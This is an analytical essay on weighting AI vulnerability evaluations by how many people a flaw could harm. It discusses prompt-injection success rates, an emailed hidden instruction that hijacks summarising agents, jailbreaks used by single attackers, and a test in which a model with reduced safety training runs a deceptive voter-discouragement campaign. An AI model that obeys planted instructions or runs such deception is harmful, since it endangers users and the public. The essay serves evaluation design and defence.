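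Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the successor's system card, which again has sections on prompt injection and on testing by the UK institute.

### One success can mean any number of victims

None of these figures measures how many people a successful attack would affect. Anthropic explains in the Fable 5.1 card that this number can be large because an attacker can hide an instruction in an email, send it to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, and hijack every agent that summarises it. The benchmark counts a working attack once, however many inboxes it could reach. Fable 5.1's 0.1% comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, and those five could differ greatly in how many people they would endanger.

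The overall rate also depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks. Attackers given 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% of the time when it wrote code, and almost never when it used other tools. If 95% of a company's agents write code and 5% operate a screen, the success rate weighted by those shares is about 0.5%. If the shares are reversed, the rate is 3.9%, eight times as high, although the test results are the same.

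Multiplying an attack's success rate by a product's number of users doesn't give the number of victims, because the rate measures only how often attempted attacks succeed, and most users may never encounter an attack. A 1% success rate on a product with 100 million users therefore doesn't imply a million victims.

A few tests come closer to measuring scalability. In one, Anthropic has models run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media. One of the test's two danger thresholds requires that the model can run the whole operation with less than 10% human oversight, which roughly measures how much labour the attacker needs for each additional target. A version of the model with reduced safety training scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 on a campaign to discourage voting. But the audience was other copies of Claude, so the score does not show how many real people the campaign would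 persuade, and Anthropic called the result inconclusive.

Evaluators can also consider reach when choosing what to test. According to Mowshowitz, the Fable 5.2 card includes a test of whether the model tends to publish harmful content to public package registries, the channel through which the LiteLLM malware spread. Anthropic lists self-spreading malware and supply-chain compromise among the uses its filters should always block, but says it might one day let verified professionals do ordinary penetration testing. In both cases, reach may affect what the company tests or blocks, but not how it scores a failure.

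Researchers have proposed weighting attack success rates by factors other than reach. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) weights each answer by how much harmful content it contains. Under the usual method, a model that refuses but still reveals 30% of the dangerous information gets the same score as one that reveals nothing. In 3,312 tests of three older models, the ordinary success rate was 22.6% and the weighted rate was 52.7%. These weights measure something like severity, so an answer that could hurt one person counts as much as an equally detailed answer that could hurt thousands.

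### How reach changes the ranking

Suppose an evaluator finds two flaws. Flaw A would cost 10 people $100,000 each, and flaw B would cost 50,000 people $200 each.

| | People harmed | Harm per person | Total harm | Rank by severity | Rank by expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 10 | $100,000 | $1 million | 1 | 2 |
| Flaw B | 50,000 | $200 | $10 million | 2 | 1 |

Flaw A is 500 times as severe as flaw B, but flaw B does ten times as much total harm. If a company could repair only one and chose by severity, it would fix flaw A, preventing $1 million of harm and allowing $10 million.

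This assumes that attackers are equally likely to exploit both flaws. If they are certain to exploit A, B has the higher expected harm only if the chance that they exploit B is above 10%.

It also assumes that a dollar of harm counts the same whoever loses it. Someone who loses $100,000 may lose their home, while someone who loses $200 may have an unpleasant month. If the larger loss is more than 5,000 times as bad as the smaller one, rather than the 500 times implied by the dollar amounts, A is the worse flaw. People can reasonably disagree about how much worse the larger loss is, but they can only weigh this if the evaluator reports both the number of people harmed and the harm to each.

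Another reason to measure reach is that some of the best defences reduce it without making attacks less likely to work. For example, a software publisher can send each update to 1% of its users on the first day and to the rest later. If Cline had done this with its editor extension, at most 50,000 of its five million installations would have received a malicious version on the first day. The dependency cooldowns that PyPI recommends work similarly. Neither defence would improve a company's score in an evaluation that measured only how often the model obeys a planted instruction.

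### Attacks that one person can turn into a disaster

A jailbreak used by one person can matter more than one used by a million. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which individuals used AI models to plan mass shootings and bombings. If evaluators measured reach by counting the people who have a jailbreak, they would give the lowest possible weight to a jailbreak known only to a single terrorist.

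The solution is to count the people harmed. The number of people who have the jailbreak still matters, but only as one part of the calculation:

expected number harmed = people who have the jailbreak × share who attempt an attack × chance that an attempt works × people harmed by a working attack

Suppose a successful attack would harm 5,000 people. If a jailbreak is private to one skilled terrorist, who is certain to try the attack and has a 10% chance of success, the expected number harmed is 500. If the jailbreak is public and 100,000 curious people have it, but only one tries the attack and has a 1% chance of success, the expected number is 50. With these invented numbers, the private jailbreak is ten times as dangerous as the public one.

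Expected harm can still be misleading when the worst outcome is very unlikely, because nobody can reliably estimate a chance as small as 1 in 100,000. Suppose one flaw has that chance of leading to a million deaths, and another is almost certain to lead to 20. The expected number of deaths is 10 for the first flaw and about 20 for the second, so the second ranks higher. But if the first flaw's true chance is 1 in 1,000, its expected number of deaths is 1,000, and the ranking reverses.

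Evaluators can deal with this by setting a severity threshold that reach cannot lower:

priority = the higher of the severity level and the expected-harm level

A flaw that could help someone kill thousands of people would then get top priority even if the product had few users, and a mild flaw could gain priority if it affected enough people. Anthropic's draft scale for hacking jailbreaks already has a similar minimum, since assessors may raise the level but not lower it.

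FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their test results, also sets the same requirements regardless of how many users a model has. Under the standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds it covers can reliably get help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

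A threshold for top priority is useful only if few flaws exceed it, and most jailbreaks would exceed it if a frightening subject were enough to qualify. The threshold should therefore depend on how much a flaw adds to what an attacker can already do. The jailbreak that led to the shutdown of Fable 5 involved hacking, but by Anthropic's account several weaker models could do the same things, so it would not have qualified.

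### People and systems that attackers single out

Journalists, dissidents and power companies often face attackers who want one particular target. These attackers may be governments that can afford to spend a lot on each victim, so these targets get little protection from an attack being too expensive to use on many people.

The weight given to an infrastructure attack depends mostly on what the evaluator counts. An attack on a power company compromises one organisation but harms everyone who loses electricity, so an evaluator who counts people harmed instead of systems compromised will give it a high weight.

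Changing the unit of measurement doesn't work as well when the victim is a journalist. If a government reads one reporter's messages, the reporter's sources may go to prison and other sources may stop talking to the press, but there is no agreed way to count those losses. Suppose a flaw lets an attacker read one person's messages through their AI assistant, at $50,000 per target. It might have twenty victims in a year. Any ranking that gives much weight to reach will put this flaw near the bottom, whatever unit it uses.

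Companies can keep such flaws on a separate list, with its own repair deadlines. They can also offer stronger protection to the people most at risk, as Apple does with Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that switches off features spyware could exploit. Both measures take decisions about these users out of the general ranking, which is probably better than looking for a weight that suits everyone.

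### Reach depends on how people use the model

The same model can be more or less vulnerable in different products. In one set of tests, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.3% of harmful requests sent through Anthropic's interface for programmers with no additional instructions. On Anthropic's consumer website, where the company adds its own safety instructions, the figure was 0.5%. An attack's success can also depend on the user's account. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

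Reach varies even more. An evaluator testing a model before release does not know how many companies will build on it or what they will let their agents do. The number of users can also change quickly, as it did for Cline's extension.

This is a good reason not to ask model testers for a single, permanent reach score. They can instead report success rates separately for each setting, as Anthropic does for coding, tools and computer screens. Each company using the model can then multiply those rates by its number of agents and recalculate when that number changes.

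The estimates don't have to be precise. In the example above, flaw B does ten times as much harm as flaw A, so an evaluator whose estimate of B's reach was off by a factor of five would still rank the two correctly. Broad ranges, such as "10,000 to 1 million people", would often be enough, and companies might be more willing to disclose them than exact figures.

### How a reach score could go wrong

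Companies that want a better score could choose a counting method that lowers the number of victims, for instance by treating Mercor as a single victim. A security vendor has the opposite incentive and could add up the overlapping installation counts of the Paperclip skills. Evaluators can limit such manipulation by requiring a unit and a stage (exposed, compromised or harmed) for every figure.

Weighting each flaw separately could also lead defenders to neglect small products. A program with 10,000 users gets a thousandth of the weight of one with ten million. But if attackers find a flaw in each of 1,000 small programs, they can reach just as many people. Language models make this more likely because they make exploits easier to write. Evaluators should therefore add up the reach of flaws that have a common cause, or that one automated tool can find and exploit.

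CVSS leaves the number of users out of its base score. Including reach in a severity score would make it harder to interpret. If a flaw's score rose from 6 to 7, a reader could not tell whether the attack had become more damaging or the product more popular.

### Three ways to use reach

Evaluators could multiply a vulnerability's score by its reach, report reach next to severity, or leave reach out of the published results and use it only to decide which flaws to fix first.

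| Design | Data it needs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply reach into the score | A number of people for every flaw | One ranking by expected harm | Unknown or outdated figures distort the whole score |
| Report reach beside severity | A range, with the unit and stage specified | Readers can see and question both figures | Readers may look only at severity |
| Use reach only to order repairs | Current users, permissions and repair times | Companies can use private, up-to-date data | Outsiders cannot check the decisions |

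Multiplication is easy to combine with scores that add up points, such as Anthropic's. If each point stands for a factor of ten, the score is the logarithm of total harm:

score = log₁₀(people harmed) + log₁₀(average harm in dollars)

Flaw A scores 1 + 5 = 6, and flaw B scores about 4.7 + 2.3 = 7. The one-point difference means B does ten times as much harm. But the formula can't produce a score when the number of people is unknown, as it is for most of the cases compared earlier. An assessor would have to guess, and readers could easily mistake the guess for a measurement.

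If evaluators report reach separately from severity, they can write "unknown" for reach. A report might state that a flaw has medium severity and could expose between 100,000 and a million people through automatic updates. But people may ignore the reach estimate, just as most organisations ignore the optional parts of CVSS, according to Resilient Cyber.

The order of repairs should depend on how long each repair takes as well as on reach. Suppose flaw A does $1 million of harm for every month it stays open, flaw B does $10 million, and a single team can repair A in a day and B in 20 days. If the team starts with B, the two flaws do about $7.4 million of harm before both are repaired. If it starts with A, they do about $7.0 million. The team should start with the flaw that has the higher monthly harm divided by repair time, which here is A, even though B does more harm per month.

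Reporting reach alongside severity seems the best choice for published model evaluations, because it keeps severity comparable between products and shows where data is missing. Companies that run AI products know more about their own users, so they can multiply reach by severity when they plan repairs, with a severity threshold to protect against rare disasters. Multiplying reach into a public score is the weakest option for now, because too few of the necessary numbers exist.

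### Who has the data

| Data | Who has it | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Companies that run the model or products built on it | Published totals, and download counts for open-weight models |
| Agents' permissions | The companies and people who set up the agents | Settings in public code repositories |
| Shared components | Package registries and sites that host code | A great deal, such as the 2,337 packages that list LiteLLM |
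| Automatic updates | Software publishers and extension marketplaces | Installation totals, but rarely how many update by themselves |

No single organisation has all of this information. A model's developer can count the requests another company sends, but may not know whether that company's agent can publish software or spend money. That company knows its agent's permissions, but may not know how many other programs depend on what the agent publishes. Cline's sorting agent seemed to endanger only Cline until Khan traced the path from the agent to the publishing credentials.

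Government institutes could ask for some of these figures in confidence. CNAS wants the US standards institute's AI centre and the National Security Agency to meet monthly with developers to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Developers could also use these meetings to share rough ranges for how many people depend on a vulnerable model or component.

### How the EU AI Act counts users

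European law already uses reach to decide which AI models need stricter rules, though not which flaws to repair first. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Its effects must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer through the companies that build on it to their customers.

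The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model below this limit, based on criteria listed in an annex, which include the number of registered end-users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market because of its reach if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

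The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, but it does not tell them to give a flaw more weight if it affects more people. The 2025 Code of Practice, which helps developers comply, lists dependence on reach among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. It also lists asymmetric impact, where a few people or events cause disproportionate harm, so the Code covers a terrorist with a private jailbreak as well as an attack on millions of users.

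The annex's user counts would be most useful for estimating the reach of prompt injection and backdoors, which often harm the model's own users, and much less useful for jailbreaks, which mostly harm other people.
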